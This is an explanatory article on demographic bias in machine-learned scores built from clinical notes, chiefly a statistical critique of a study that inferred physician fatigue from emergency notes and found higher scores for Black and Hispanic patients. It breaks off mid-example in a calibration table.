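# Demographic bias in machine-learned scores built from clinical notes

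## How a clinical note becomes a score

In a clinical note, a doctor, nurse or other clinician describes a patient's visit or hospital stay. Hospitals store these notes as electronic text, and researchers train statistical models to calculate a number from them, called a score, such as the chance that the patient will die in hospital or return within a month. Average scores can differ by patients' race, sex or age, and it is often hard to tell whether the difference comes from the care, the patients' health or the way the model calculates the score.

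This kind of bias became widely known in 2019 through an algorithm that predicted health care cost as a stand-in for health need. In a newer case based on text, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023) describes a model trained to estimate a doctor's fatigue from an emergency department note the doctor wrote. The model gave higher fatigue scores to notes about Black and Hispanic patients, although the doctors who wrote them had worked no more days that week.

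### What a note contains

The US federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2025) defines clinical notes as "narrative patient data" in its standard for exchanging health records, and lists five types, including the discharge summary and the progress note. The emergency notes in the fatigue study come from one urban hospital, date from 2010 to 2012, and average 328 words. Most have a history of present illness (why the patient came), a physical examination, and an assessment and plan, where the doctor reasons toward a diagnosis. The wording reflects both facts about the patient and the doctor's choices about what to mention and how to put it, and nothing in the text marks which is which.

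AI scribes now draft many clinical notes. The software records the conversation and produces a draft, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). At one large health system, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months (*Beyond human ears*). *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) stresses that the draft is not a direct record of the visit, since the audio goes through several stages of processing before it becomes text. A language model partly writes these notes, a complication that the 2010–2012 notes do not have.

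### From words to numbers

A program must turn the text into numbers, called note features, before a model can use it. The simplest way is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary gets a column, and each patient's notes become a row of counts. This "bag of words" discards word order, so "denies pain, reports fever" and "denies fever, reports pain" produce identical rows. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used word counts from nursing notes at two hospitals to test whether a model could infer a patient's race.

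Hsu and colleagues mostly pooled words into categories instead. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a collection of word lists for tracking an author's state of mind, and computed the share of each note's words that fall on each list. The insight list includes "think" and "believe", the certainty list includes "clear" and "never", and the anger list includes "lying" and "assault". A plain dictionary match would misclassify some of these words in medical notes. It would count "clear" as certainty when a doctor writes that the lungs are clear, and "lying" as anger when a doctor writes that the patient was lying on her side. Anger words are also rare. They average 0.09% of a note's words, or about 0.3 words in a typical note, so a single mention of an assault changes that feature substantially.

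Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text from the words before it. The model gives every word that actually occurs a probability. Multiplying these gives $p(X)$, the probability of the whole text, and for a text of $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity}(X) = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(X)}.$$

Perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every word a probability of one tenth. Stock phrases lower it and unusual details raise it. It also depends on the language model used. The fatigue study used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because the notes had to stay on the hospital's computers, which could not run a much larger model. The researchers trained it further on notes from the same emergency department, so a low-perplexity note in that study is roughly one that resembles the department's other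 notes.

An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Passages with similar content tend to get similar lists. Adam and colleagues also tried embeddings, using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Embeddings can capture word order and context, which word counts lose. But the individual numbers have no names, so an auditor cannot identify one as, say, the share of anger words. Hsu and colleagues preferred named features for that reason, and report that more complex models did no better in early trials.

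In the last step, the fatigue model, a logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers put the features on a common scale by expressing each in standard deviations, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. If note length averaged 328 words with a standard deviation of 100, a 428-word note would enter the model as +1. The largest weight in magnitude, −0.271, is on log perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A note one standard deviation below average in log perplexity, and average in everything else, would score about 0.57 instead of 0.50.

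### Label, target and score

Training sets the model's weights using examples with known answers, called labels. In the fatigue study, the labels came from the work schedule. The model learned to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least four of the days before the current shift from notes by doctors on their first shift in seven days. The researchers then compared its scores with the number of days worked in the past week. The score is meant to measure fatigue, which is called the target. Because nobody recorded fatigue, the study used days worked as a substitute, called a proxy label.

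The model's inputs are features extracted from the note's text and the patient's chief complaint (the stated reason for the visit). From these, it learns to predict workload. Hsu and colleagues call workload an "input" to fatigue, but they mean that long runs of shifts make people tired, not that workload is fed into the model. After training, the model scores a note without access to the schedule.

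Every note a doctor writes during a given shift carries the same label, because the doctor's week does not change between patients, but the fatigue score can change with each note. Two patients whom the same doctor sees an hour apart can therefore get very different scores. The researchers want this variation because they hope it follows real changes in fatigue that a schedule misses, but some of it may have nothing to do with fatigue.

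### Measuring a gap

The score gap is the difference in average score between two groups of patients, and the label gap is the difference in average label. If notes about one group average 0.53 and notes about another average 0.51, the score gap is 0.02. If the label is the number of days the doctor had worked, and it averages 2.9 for both groups, the label gap is zero. Because scores and days have different units, researchers often divide each gap by the standard deviation of the score or label. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, a score gap of 0.02 is a quarter of a standard deviation.

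Published gaps are usually regression coefficients "with controls", which means they measure differences between patients who are alike in certain other respects. Suppose night notes score 0.60 and day notes 0.50 for every patient, and one group makes half of its visits at night while the other makes a fifth. The groups' raw averages are 0.55 and 0.52, a gap of 0.03. A regression that controls for time of day compares night notes with night notes and day notes with day notes, so its coefficient for group is zero. The fatigue study controls for time, chief complaint and the individual physician. Researchers choose which controls to include, and a control can remove a difference of interest. If the first group comes at night because it has no daytime clinic, its patients' scores are still 0.03 higher on average, even though the coefficient is zero.

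The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a score ranks notes. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen note from a high-workload doctor has a higher score than a randomly chosen note from a low-workload doctor. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. If three high-workload notes score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and three low-workload notes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the high-workload note has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%. A single AUC for all patients does not show whether one group's scores are too high.

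Calibration within groups means that a score matches the observed rate in each group. If 60% of the notes about Black patients that score 0.60 came from high-workload doctors, and the same is true of 60% of those about White patients, the score is calibrated in both groups at that value. If the rates were 50% for Black patients and 60% for White patients, a score of 0.60 would overstate workload for the notes about Black patients. Checking calibration requires a recorded label, so nobody can check it for fatigue, which has no recorded value.

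### Race and sex in the health record

Each of these comparisons depends on someone having assigned the patient to a group. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports that registration clerks at one teaching hospital in New York State ask for this information and type it in, but some forget or feel too uncomfortable to ask. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that registration staff at their children's hospital in Kansas City sometimes assumed a family's race or ethnicity to avoid an awkward question. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* notes that staff in England sometimes do the same.

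The available categories also limit how patients can answer. The ONC standard still refers to federal categories from 1997, which consist of five races plus a separate question on Hispanic ethnicity (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, 2025). A 2024 revision merges the two questions and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category (U.S. Census Bureau, *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey*, 2024). Federal agencies are adopting it slowly, and the White House budget office has postponed the deadline for their action plans to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). For sex, the ONC standard requires systems to support two values, female and male, and a June 2025 update removed the field for gender identity. A study that relies only on these fields cannot examine people the categories leave out.

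In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to their census answers. Race was missing from the health record for 19.3% of patients, including 17.7% of White and 35.2% of Asian patients. Among patients with race recorded in both sources, the two disagreed for 8.0%. Census data are also imperfect, since two of the Census Bureau's own surveys disagreed about 5.1% of the people who had answered both. Errors were least common for White, Black and Asian patients and very common for multiracial patients. Cowden and colleagues surveyed 561 families and found that their hospital's records identified only 35% of the children with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

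Random errors like these shrink the measured gap between groups. If two groups of equal size truly differ by 0.020 and one patient in ten from each group is recorded as belonging to the other, the measured gap falls to 0.016. Real errors are not random, and their effect is harder to predict. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, the difference in diabetes rates between Pacific Islander and White patients was 1.4 percentage points using the health record's categories and 5.5 using the census's.

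The fatigue study compares Black, Hispanic and White patients, who are mostly the groups with better records, and uses race as patients reported it within the hospital's categories. Self-reported race is usually considered the ideal measure, but it may not suit every question. A study of whether doctors treat some patients differently on sight would need the race the doctor perceived, which no field records.

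### Three sources of a score gap

In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues represent a note as a sum, $W = Y^* + X$, where $Y^*$ is the writer's true fatigue at that moment and $X$ is the patient's characteristics. The model then applies its own function to $W$ to get the score. A group difference can enter through the writer, the patient or the model.

If doctors pay less attention to some patients, or describe them in more formulaic terms, regardless of how many days they have worked, then the difference in scores comes from the doctors writing the notes. The score would then reflect a real difference in care, though perhaps not tiredness.

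Notes can differ between groups because the patients have different illnesses and histories, so a doctor who is equally attentive to everyone still writes different words about them. For example, Adam and colleagues note that diabetes and asthma are more common among Black patients and so appear more often in their notes. They add that a different standard of care could leave a similar pattern in the text, in which case the cause would be the clinician.

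The model is the source of a difference in scores if its features or weights produce it from a harmless difference in wording. The fatigue model gives a positive weight to anger words, which include "assault". A rested doctor who records that a patient was the victim of an assault will therefore get a higher fatigue score, other things equal. The increase depends on both the patient's history and the model's treatment of the word as a sign of fatigue, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

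## A fatigue score compared with the workload it was trained on

To separate the doctor's influence on a note from the patient's, a study needs something that changes the doctor's condition but not the mix of patients. Hsu and colleagues used the shift schedule. Emergency doctors work shifts of 8 to 12 hours, often several days in a row followed by several days off. A patient might see a doctor on her fifth shift of the week or one on her first. If the two doctors see similar patients, any consistent difference between their notes should come from the doctors.

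The December 2023 preprint covers 129,228 consecutive visits by 77,854 patients. Sixty attending physicians wrote the notes over 11,592 shifts, or about 11 notes a shift. For each shift, the researchers counted the days the doctor had worked in the seven days ending with that shift, which averaged 2.88. The high-workload group, whose doctors had worked at least four earlier days in that period, makes up 14.8% of the data. The low-workload group, whose doctors were on their first shift in seven days, makes up 19%. The researchers trained the model only on these two groups, but their later tests include doctors with any workload.

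### Patients of busy and rested doctors

The design fails if busy doctors see different kinds of patients than other doctors do. A hospital might give doctors easier shifts after a heavy stretch, and doctors in this department have considerable freedom to choose their patients, so a tired one could pick the simpler cases. The model would then learn to recognize notes about simple cases and give them high fatigue scores.

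Hsu and colleagues checked this by comparing the patients of high- and low-workload doctors, controlling for time and for the individual doctor. The high-workload doctors' patients were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be female, 0.2 points less likely to be White, and about two months younger. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Of 154 chief complaints, 10 differed at the 5% significance level, compared with about eight expected by chance.

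This is good evidence that workload does not vary with the patient characteristics in the database. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can run the same check on characteristics that the database lacks, such as how sick a patient looked in the waiting room. The check supports only the claim that differences between busy and rested doctors' notes come from the doctors. It does not test whether notes about two kinds of patient read differently when the same doctor writes both.

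### What the model learned

For training, the researchers drew equal numbers of high- and low-workload notes for each chief complaint, so that the complaint alone could not predict the label. A model given only the complaint has an AUC of exactly 50.0%. The balanced sample has 44,556 notes, slightly more than the 43,730 that the two groups wrote, so some notes presumably appear twice, perhaps because one visit can have several complaints. The researchers split the sample by patient, with 32,784 notes for training and 11,772 for testing. Both parts include notes by the same sixty doctors.

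After perplexity, the largest weights are on certainty words (+0.158), first-person singular pronouns such as "I" (−0.143), stopwords such as "the" and "is" (+0.126) and insight words (−0.125). Anger words have a weight of +0.072. Length (−0.050) and reading grade level (−0.011) have little effect. So a note scores high if it is formulaic and assertive and rarely uses phrases like "I think". Hsu and colleagues suggest that a doctor who writes such a note may be seeing the patient in generic terms.

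These patterns are weak, however. Log perplexity has the strongest correlation with workload of any feature, at −0.092, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the label. Some of the smaller correlations also don't fit the explanation well. For example, high-workload doctors use more certainty words but also slightly more tentative ones.

Combining the features gives an AUC of 60.1%. The model would correctly label 57.2% of the test notes as high- or low-workload, against 50% for guessing. The preprint's 95% interval for the AUC, 60.06% to 60.30%, looks too narrow for 11,772 notes. A standard formula gives about 59% to 61%, which is still well above 50%. The researchers also showed pairs of notes to Vicuna-7B, a small general-purpose language model from 2023, and asked which doctor was more fatigued. Its AUC was 53.5%.

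An AUC of 60% would be poor if the model's purpose were to recover the schedule, but the schedule is already on file. Hsu and colleagues hope that many of the model's errors reflect fatigue. For example, a doctor who slept badly before her first shift of the week might write like someone on her fifth, so the model would overestimate her workload while still detecting her fatigue. But the AUC could also be low because the scores are mostly noise or reflect something other than fatigue. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers needed other measures of fatigue that had not been used in training.

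### Checks against nights, irregular hours and patient load

The researchers compared the fatigue score with three other measures in a held-out set of 34,175 notes, controlling for the patient's demographics and chief complaint and for the individual physician. The first was whether the patient arrived between 1:00 and 5:59 a.m., when only the overnight doctor takes new patients. The second was how much the doctor's start times had varied over the past week, since a doctor who starts at 7 a.m. every day has a steadier body clock than one who also starts at 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. The third was the number of patients the doctor had already seen on that shift. The score rose with all three and with days worked.

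The relationships are small. The published coefficients describe what happens when the score rises by a full unit, from 0 to 1, which is far more than notes normally differ. A rise of 0.1 is more realistic, and it goes with:

- 0.04 more days worked in the past week
- a 0.5 percentage point higher chance that the note comes from the overnight period
- 0.11 more patients already seen on the shift
- an increase of 0.55 in the variance of start times, where a week of starts at 7 a.m., 5 p.m., 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. again has a variance of about 47

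The signs all agree, which is hard to explain if the score is pure noise. The score seems to respond to something about a doctor's working conditions, and not just to a few doctors' personal style, since the regressions compare each doctor with herself. It is less clear that the cause is tiredness. Doctors hurry when they have many patients, and hurried notes are probably more formulaic whether or not the doctor is tired. Night patients may also differ in ways that the chief complaint misses. Hsu and colleagues say that they use "fatigue" as a shorthand that includes reduced attention and engagement, which makes the claim easier to defend but less specific. They also say that scores rise as the night goes on, but the slope (1.79, with a standard error of 1.34) is not distinguishable from zero. The preprint doesn't mention any adjustment for the fact that all notes from a shift share one workload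 value, so the uncertainty about workload is probably larger than the reported standard errors.

### Testing for heart attack

The researchers also asked whether high-scoring notes are associated with worse decisions. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test or a catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. These tests are costly and sometimes risky, and many find nothing. The share that come back positive is called the yield, and a low yield suggests that doctors are testing the wrong people.

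Among the 1,017 held-out visits that led to a test, the yield was 17.9% lower in relative terms for each standard deviation of the fatigue score. The regression coefficient is −0.2668 per full unit of score, or about 2.6 percentage points per standard deviation. Together, the two figures imply that roughly one test in seven was positive. The number of days worked had no detectable effect (−0.0062 per day, standard error 0.009). Hsu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that their score measures fatigue better than the schedule does. A journal version followed in July 2025, and the University of Chicago's announcement of it, *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, puts the fall in yield at 19%.

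This is the study's most important validation result, but also one of its weaker ones. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.130, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points per standard deviation to almost no fall. The workload result is also imprecise and is compatible with a drop of up to 2.4 points for each extra day worked, so it does not show that long weeks are harmless.

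Patients' risk of a heart attack could also explain why predictable notes accompany negative tests, even if fatigue plays no part. A patient with vague chest discomfort and no history of heart disease gives the doctor little to write except stock phrases, and is also unlikely to test positive. The regression controls for demographics and chief complaint but not for this risk.

### Workload and score by patient group

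The central comparison uses two regressions, one predicting the label, in days worked, and the other predicting the score. Both include the same patient characteristics and controls for time, chief complaint and physician. The first two columns of figures below come from Hsu and colleagues, with standard errors in parentheses. The third column and the last row are calculated from those figures, using a standard deviation of 0.097, derived in the next part.

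| Patient characteristic | Days the doctor worked | Fatigue score | Score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (vs. White) | −0.0009 (0.017) | +0.0112 (0.001) | +0.12 |
| Hispanic (vs. White) | −0.0125 (0.018) | +0.0192 (0.001) | +0.20 |
| Other (vs. White) | −0.0213 (0.027) | +0.0086 (0.002) | +0.09 |
| Female (vs. male) | +0.0041 (0.015) | −0.003 (0.001) | −0.03 |
| Age, per year | +0.0006 | −0.0003 (0.00003) | −0.003 |
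| Age, per forty years | +0.024 | −0.012 | −0.12 |

No difference in the workload column is statistically significant. Doctors who saw Black patients had worked an average of 0.0009 fewer days than those who saw White patients, or about one day per 1,100 visits. Allowing for the standard error, the true difference could be as large as 0.034 days in either direction.

The workload difference of 0.034 days is too small to explain the Black–White gap in scores. If the scores of high- and low-workload notes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 60.1% means that their averages differ by about 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.035 in score units. That is the difference between doctors whose workloads differ by at least four days. At that rate, 0.034 days would change the score by about 0.0003, or one-fortieth of the Black–White gap.

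In the score column, every difference except the one for sex is at least several times its standard error. The gap for Black patients is about a third of the gap between notes from light and heavy weeks, and the gap for Hispanic patients is more than half.

The regression compares each doctor's notes with that doctor's other notes, so the gap can't be explained by Black patients tending to see doctors whose style scores high. The controls also rule out Black patients arriving at busier times of day as an explanation. The control for chief complaint is weaker because the categories are broad. The most common one, abdominal pain, covers 35,895 visits by patients with anything from a passing cramp to cancer.

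Age deserves more attention than the preprint gives it. The score falls by 0.0003 for each year of the patient's age, so a note about a 65-year-old scores about 0.012 lower than one about a 25-year-old, a difference the same size as the Black–White gap. Doctors could be paying closer attention to older patients. But older patients also tend to have more diagnoses, operations and drugs, and notes that record these contain more details that a language model would fail to predict. If patients' histories can produce a gap of this size for age, they might do so for race too, and these regressions can't distinguish between the two explanations for either gap.

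Hsu and colleagues interpret the racial gap as evidence about the doctors. They call it an implicit form of inequality in care that human readers would miss, and discuss it alongside earlier studies of openly stigmatizing language in notes. They suggest that a doctor's state of mind can change from one patient to the next in a way that resembles fatigue in the notes, but they do not claim that doctors are sleepier when they see Black patients. An appendix supports this with a formal argument, which works only if differences between the patients themselves do not affect the score.

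### What "12% higher" means

According to the abstract, notes about Black and Hispanic patients have "12% and 21% higher predicted fatigue" than notes about White patients. The coefficients, 0.0112 and 0.0192, are only about 2% and 4% of the average score, which should be about 0.5 because half of the training notes came from each workload group. Most readers would take the abstract to mean much larger differences, with a typical score rising from, say, 0.50 to 0.56 or 0.60.

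The percentages make sense as shares of a standard deviation. The preprint does not state the standard deviation of the scores, but the published numbers imply one. Hsu and colleagues report a second regression, whose table lists neither sex nor age, with coefficients of 0.0118 for Black patients and 0.0202 for Hispanic patients. Dividing by 0.12 and 0.21 gives

$$\frac{0.0118}{0.12} \approx 0.098 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.0202}{0.21} \approx 0.096,$$

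so a standard deviation of about 0.097 fits both. The coefficients in the table above would give about 0.092 instead. Either way, "12% higher" almost certainly means 12% of a standard deviation.

If a note about a Black patient and a note about a White patient were alike in everything the regression controls for, the note about the Black patient would have the higher score about 53% of the time. For a Hispanic patient compared with a White patient, it would be about 56%. Both figures again assume that the scores follow bell curves. These are modest differences in averages, and the groups overlap so heavily that a reader can infer very little about any single note. The differences could still matter if a hospital used a cutoff to decide which notes to review, because small shifts in an average can produce larger relative differences at the extremes.

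### Night shifts and language

Hsu and colleagues compare the size of the racial gaps with the effect of the overnight shift. In a regression that includes both, an overnight note scores 0.0052 higher than a daytime note. The gap is 0.0119 for Black patients and 0.0202 for Hispanic patients, or 2.3 and 3.9 times as large. The overnight estimate has a standard error of 0.002, so the ratio for Black patients could be from about 1.3 to 9.

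The comparison seems to suggest that a patient being Black affects a doctor's attention more than working at 4 a.m. does, which would be alarming. It also gives a reason to doubt the score. Night work is one of the surest causes of fatigue in an emergency department, so a good measure of fatigue should respond to it strongly, but this one responds more to the patient's ethnicity. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether doctors really differ that much in how they engage with different patients or the score is a weak measure of fatigue that picks up a good deal of information about the patient.

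The researchers tested whether language barriers explain the Hispanic–White gap, since a doctor who doesn't share a language with the patient may get a thinner history and fall back on standard phrases. They split Hispanic patients by reported primary language. The gap with White patients was 0.0192 for those who reported English and 0.0211 for those who reported Spanish, a difference within the margin of error. A language barrier therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, because most of it remains among patients who reported English. Language was the only specific alternative explanation for the racial gaps that the researchers tested in the preprint beyond the standard controls.

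### Which words produce the gap

The preprint by Hsu and colleagues does not report which features make the scores differ by race, which would be a natural next step. According to its caption, a table in the appendix lists each feature's correlation with workload, the yield of heart attack testing and whether the patient is non-White, but the table has only the workload column.

The missing numbers would help explain the score gap. The fatigue model computes a weighted sum of its features, then converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. A group difference in that sum is therefore exactly the total, across features, of each feature's weight times the group difference in that feature. Near the middle of the scale, a score gap of 0.0112 corresponds to a difference of about 0.045 in the sum. Either of two differences in notes about Black patients would alone produce all of it: average log perplexity lower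 by a sixth of a standard deviation (0.045 / 0.271), or an average share of anger words higher by 0.6 standard deviations (0.045 / 0.072).

These two cases would call for different conclusions. More predictable notes might mean that doctors write about Black patients more generically, or that those patients more often have conditions the department sees every day. More anger words could mean that more of the patients were victims of assault. Hsu and colleagues point out that assault cases do not go disproportionately to high-workload doctors. This addresses the concern about the training label but not the one about race, because assault could be unrelated to workload and still be more common in one group's notes. Anyone with access to the notes could do the calculation in an afternoon.

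### Scores for machine-written notes

The researchers also used the model to score real histories of present illness and ones generated by a language model. They cut off each of 1,471 held-out notes where that section begins and had the language model write it. In the body of the preprint, Hsu and colleagues report that predicted fatigue is 74% higher for the generated histories, but in the abstract they report 17%.

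The 74% has the same problem of units as the racial gaps. The appendix gives each set of histories as a "deviation from the mean":

| Source of the history | Deviation from the mean score | Log perplexity | Anger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, always taking the likeliest next word | +189% | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| Language model, drawing words at random by probability | +8% | 1.33 | 0.12% |
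| Doctor | −66% | 1.61 | 0.09% |

The 74% is the distance from −66 to +8. It is plausible as a share of a standard deviation, which would make the gap 0.74 × 0.097, or about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. It cannot be a share of the mean, because a score 189% above a mean of about 0.5 would be around 1.45, and no score can exceed 1. The abstract's figure may be the same gap expressed as a share of the average score for the doctors' histories. If that average was about 0.44, a gap of 0.07 would be 16 or 17% of it. The preprint does not confirm this, and it would mean that the abstract uses one unit for race and another for machine-written text.

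A more serious limitation is that the generated histories came from the same kind of model that the study used to measure perplexity, a GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters. A model that writes by choosing words it rates as likely will produce text that is easy for it to predict. Because perplexity has the largest weight in the fatigue score, the generated text was bound to score high, especially in the version that always chose the likeliest word. Hsu and colleagues regard predictability as inherent in the way language models work, which is partly right. But text from a different model could be as hard for GPT-2 to predict as a doctor's, and the experiment does not test that. The University of Chicago attributes the 74% to "popular AI language models", a description that does not fit the small GPT-2 in the preprint.

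Newer studies partly support this. *Large Language Model Empowered Privacy-Protected Framework for PHI Annotation in Clinical Notes* (2025) also reports higher perplexity for real clinical notes than for synthetic ones, though the difference was slight for its most realistic synthetic notes. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), Liu, Soni and Nguyen had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite millions of hospital notes. The rewritten notes were shorter, with longer sentences and more general vocabulary, and they left out many details. In the fatigue model, a shorter note raises the score a little and a higher reading grade lowers it a little, so these changes would partly cancel and the result would depend mostly on perplexity.

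Liu and colleagues also trained models on the rewritten notes to predict death in hospital and readmission, and found no significant change in fairness by age, sex or ethnicity. Those predictions depend mostly on clinical facts, which stay the same when the style changes. The fatigue score depends on style, so their finding is no reassurance about its fairness.

Few doctors sign a machine's text untouched, and their edits change some of the features the fatigue model uses. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes for 62,811 note sections from outpatient clinics. Where doctors replaced text, they added hedging words to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. A typical edit changed "likely" to "possibly". The drafts therefore tended to sound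 surer than the doctors wanted. Certainty words have the second-largest weight in the fatigue model, so a doctor who edits her draft carefully might get a lower score than one who signs it unchanged. The score would then partly reflect her diligence and the software's usual wording.

Emergency departments have begun to use these tools too. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors at one institution used an AI scribe for 1,881 of 10,344 emergency visits (18.2%). The effect on notes varies. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which emergency notes became shorter with AI, and another in which doctors contributed more text with AI than with human scribes. A fatigue model trained on notes from 2010 to 2012 could not distinguish the effects of tiredness from those of using a scribe. If doctors use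 scribes more often with some groups of patients than with others, that difference alone could create or close a gap in scores between the groups.

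## Why a score can differ by group when its label does not

Hsu and colleagues support their reading of the racial gap with the formal model in their appendix, where a note, $W$, is the sum of the doctor's true fatigue, $Y^*$, and the patient's characteristics, $X$. Fatigue is itself the sum of the doctor's workload over the past week, $Y$, and everything else that makes her more or less tired as she writes. The preprint calls this remainder "idiosyncratic shocks", and $D$ stands for it here:

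$$W = Y^* + X = Y + D + X.$$

Each term is a single number, so $W$ is something like how formulaic the note is, and not the text itself.

The model learns to predict a doctor's workload from the text of a note. Hsu and colleagues assume that workload affects a note only by making the doctor tired. If so, any traces of workload that the model finds are traces of tiredness. Other causes of tiredness would leave the same traces, so the score would rise with them as well as with workload. The researchers therefore hope that many of the model's errors reflect fatigue.

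That much is reasonable, but their treatment of the patient is not. They write the prediction as

$$E[Y \mid W] = E[Y \mid Y, D, X] = E[Y \mid Y, D],$$

where $E[Y \mid W]$ is the average workload among notes with a given $W$. They drop $X$ in the last step because busy and rested doctors see similar patients. Once $X$ has gone, only $D$ can make the score differ between patient groups, and they conclude that the racial gap must come from the doctor's state of mind.

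### The step that drops the patient

The first equals sign is wrong because the model's input is the sum of $Y$, $D$ and $X$, not the three separate numbers. A sum of 5 could come from a tired doctor with an unusual patient, or from a rested doctor with a patient whose history calls for stock phrases, and the model has to give both notes the same score. If it had all three numbers, it would never make an error, because one of them is the workload it is meant to predict.

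The reason for dropping $X$ is too broad because it applies equally to $D$, which the preprint also assumes is unrelated to workload. Without $D$, the score would contain nothing about fatigue that the schedule lacks. $D$ and $X$ enter the note in the same way, so a model that picks up one picks up the other.

The appendix also has a short proof for the simplest linear case. It starts from $W = (Y + D)A$, where $A$ is a constant, and so omits the patient term, $X$. The algebra is correct and shows that the score is a scaled-down copy of $Y + D$. With $X$ included, the same algebra makes the score a scaled-down copy of $Y + D + X$. The calculation with $X$ and those that follow are not from the preprint, though some resemble published ones.

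The best straight-line prediction of $Y$ from $W$ has a slope equal to their covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) divided by the variance of $W$. Because $Y$ is unrelated to $D$ and $X$, its covariance with the sum is just its own variance:

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}, \qquad \text{score} = \text{constant} + bW.$$

The score gap between two patient groups is $b$ times the gap in $W$. If the label gap is zero, this leaves

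$$\text{score gap} = b \times (\text{gap in } D + \text{gap in } X).$$

Suppose workload has a variance of 1 and notes have a variance of 10, so $b = 0.1$. Two groups of patients see doctors who are equally busy and equally tired and who treat both groups the same way, but one group's medical histories make its notes one unit more formulaic. The label gap is 0, but the score gap is 0.1. The scores have a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the score gap is about 0.32 standard deviations, larger than either racial gap in the fatigue study.

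Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the score cancels the slope $b$, so a model that barely predicts its label can have as large a standardized gap as one that predicts it well.

### Why a good fit to workload does not help

In the example, workload accounts for 1 unit of the notes' variance. The other 9 belong to $D$ and $X$, and nothing in the training data shows how to divide them. Here are two possible divisions, assuming that $D$ and $X$ are unrelated:

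| | Shocks dominate | Patients dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of workload, shocks, patient traits | 1, 8, 1 | 1, 1, 8 |
| Correlation of score with workload | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of score with true fatigue | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of workload with true fatigue | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If shocks dominate, Hsu and colleagues are right that the score measures fatigue much better than the schedule does, but if patients dominate, the schedule is the better measure. The model predicts workload equally well in both cases, so we can't use its accuracy to determine which case applies.

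Real notes supply more than one feature. If one feature reflected only the patient, the regression could use it to subtract the patient's part from the others. For example, if $W_1 = Y + D + X$ and $W_2 = X$, then $W_1 - W_2 = Y + D$, which is what the researchers want. $W_2$ is useful here even though it carries no information about workload by itself. Hsu and colleagues included the chief complaint among the inputs partly for this reason. They also gave the model summary features instead of the words themselves, to keep it from exploiting what a note is about.

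So the leak is probably smaller than in the one-number case. It still includes anything about the patient that changes the note's wording and that the model cannot distinguish from fatigue, such as a long surgical history in someone who came in with abdominal pain. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) derives a similar result for text embeddings, where missing information can produce a group difference even if the labels are unbiased.

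Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give a general version of the formula. They show that a linear model's average error differs between groups by the label gap minus the model's weights times the gap in its inputs. With no label gap, only the second term remains. They mostly study a different case, where the groups truly differ and the inputs are equally noisy for everyone. In their example, two groups have average labels of 1 and 4, but the model's average predictions are about 1.3 and 3.5, so the noise shrinks a true gap of 3 to about 2.2. A score gap can therefore be smaller or larger than the label gap even when no one has treated the groups differently.

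Khani and Liang also added noise to real data on crime rates, law students and secondary school pupils. In most comparisons, the noise made the average error differ more between groups. The exception was men and women in the law school data, who already had similar averages. Random noise alone does not widen the difference in error when groups have similar averages. The fatigue score has a different problem, because its inputs differ by group while its label does not.

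### Equal workloads and calibration

In a made-up department, doctors wrote 200 notes about each of two patient groups, half in busy weeks and half in rested ones, so the label gap is zero. Each note is either formulaic or detailed. The doctors write formulaic notes 20 percentage points more often in busy weeks than in rested ones. In both kinds of week, they also write them 20 points more often about group A than about group B.

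| Notes | Number | By busy doctors | Share by busy doctors | Score from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, formulaic | 120 | 70 | 0.583 | 0.60 |
| Group A, detailed | 80 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Group B, formulaic | 80 | 50 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Group B, detailed | 120 | 50 | 0.417 | 0.40 |

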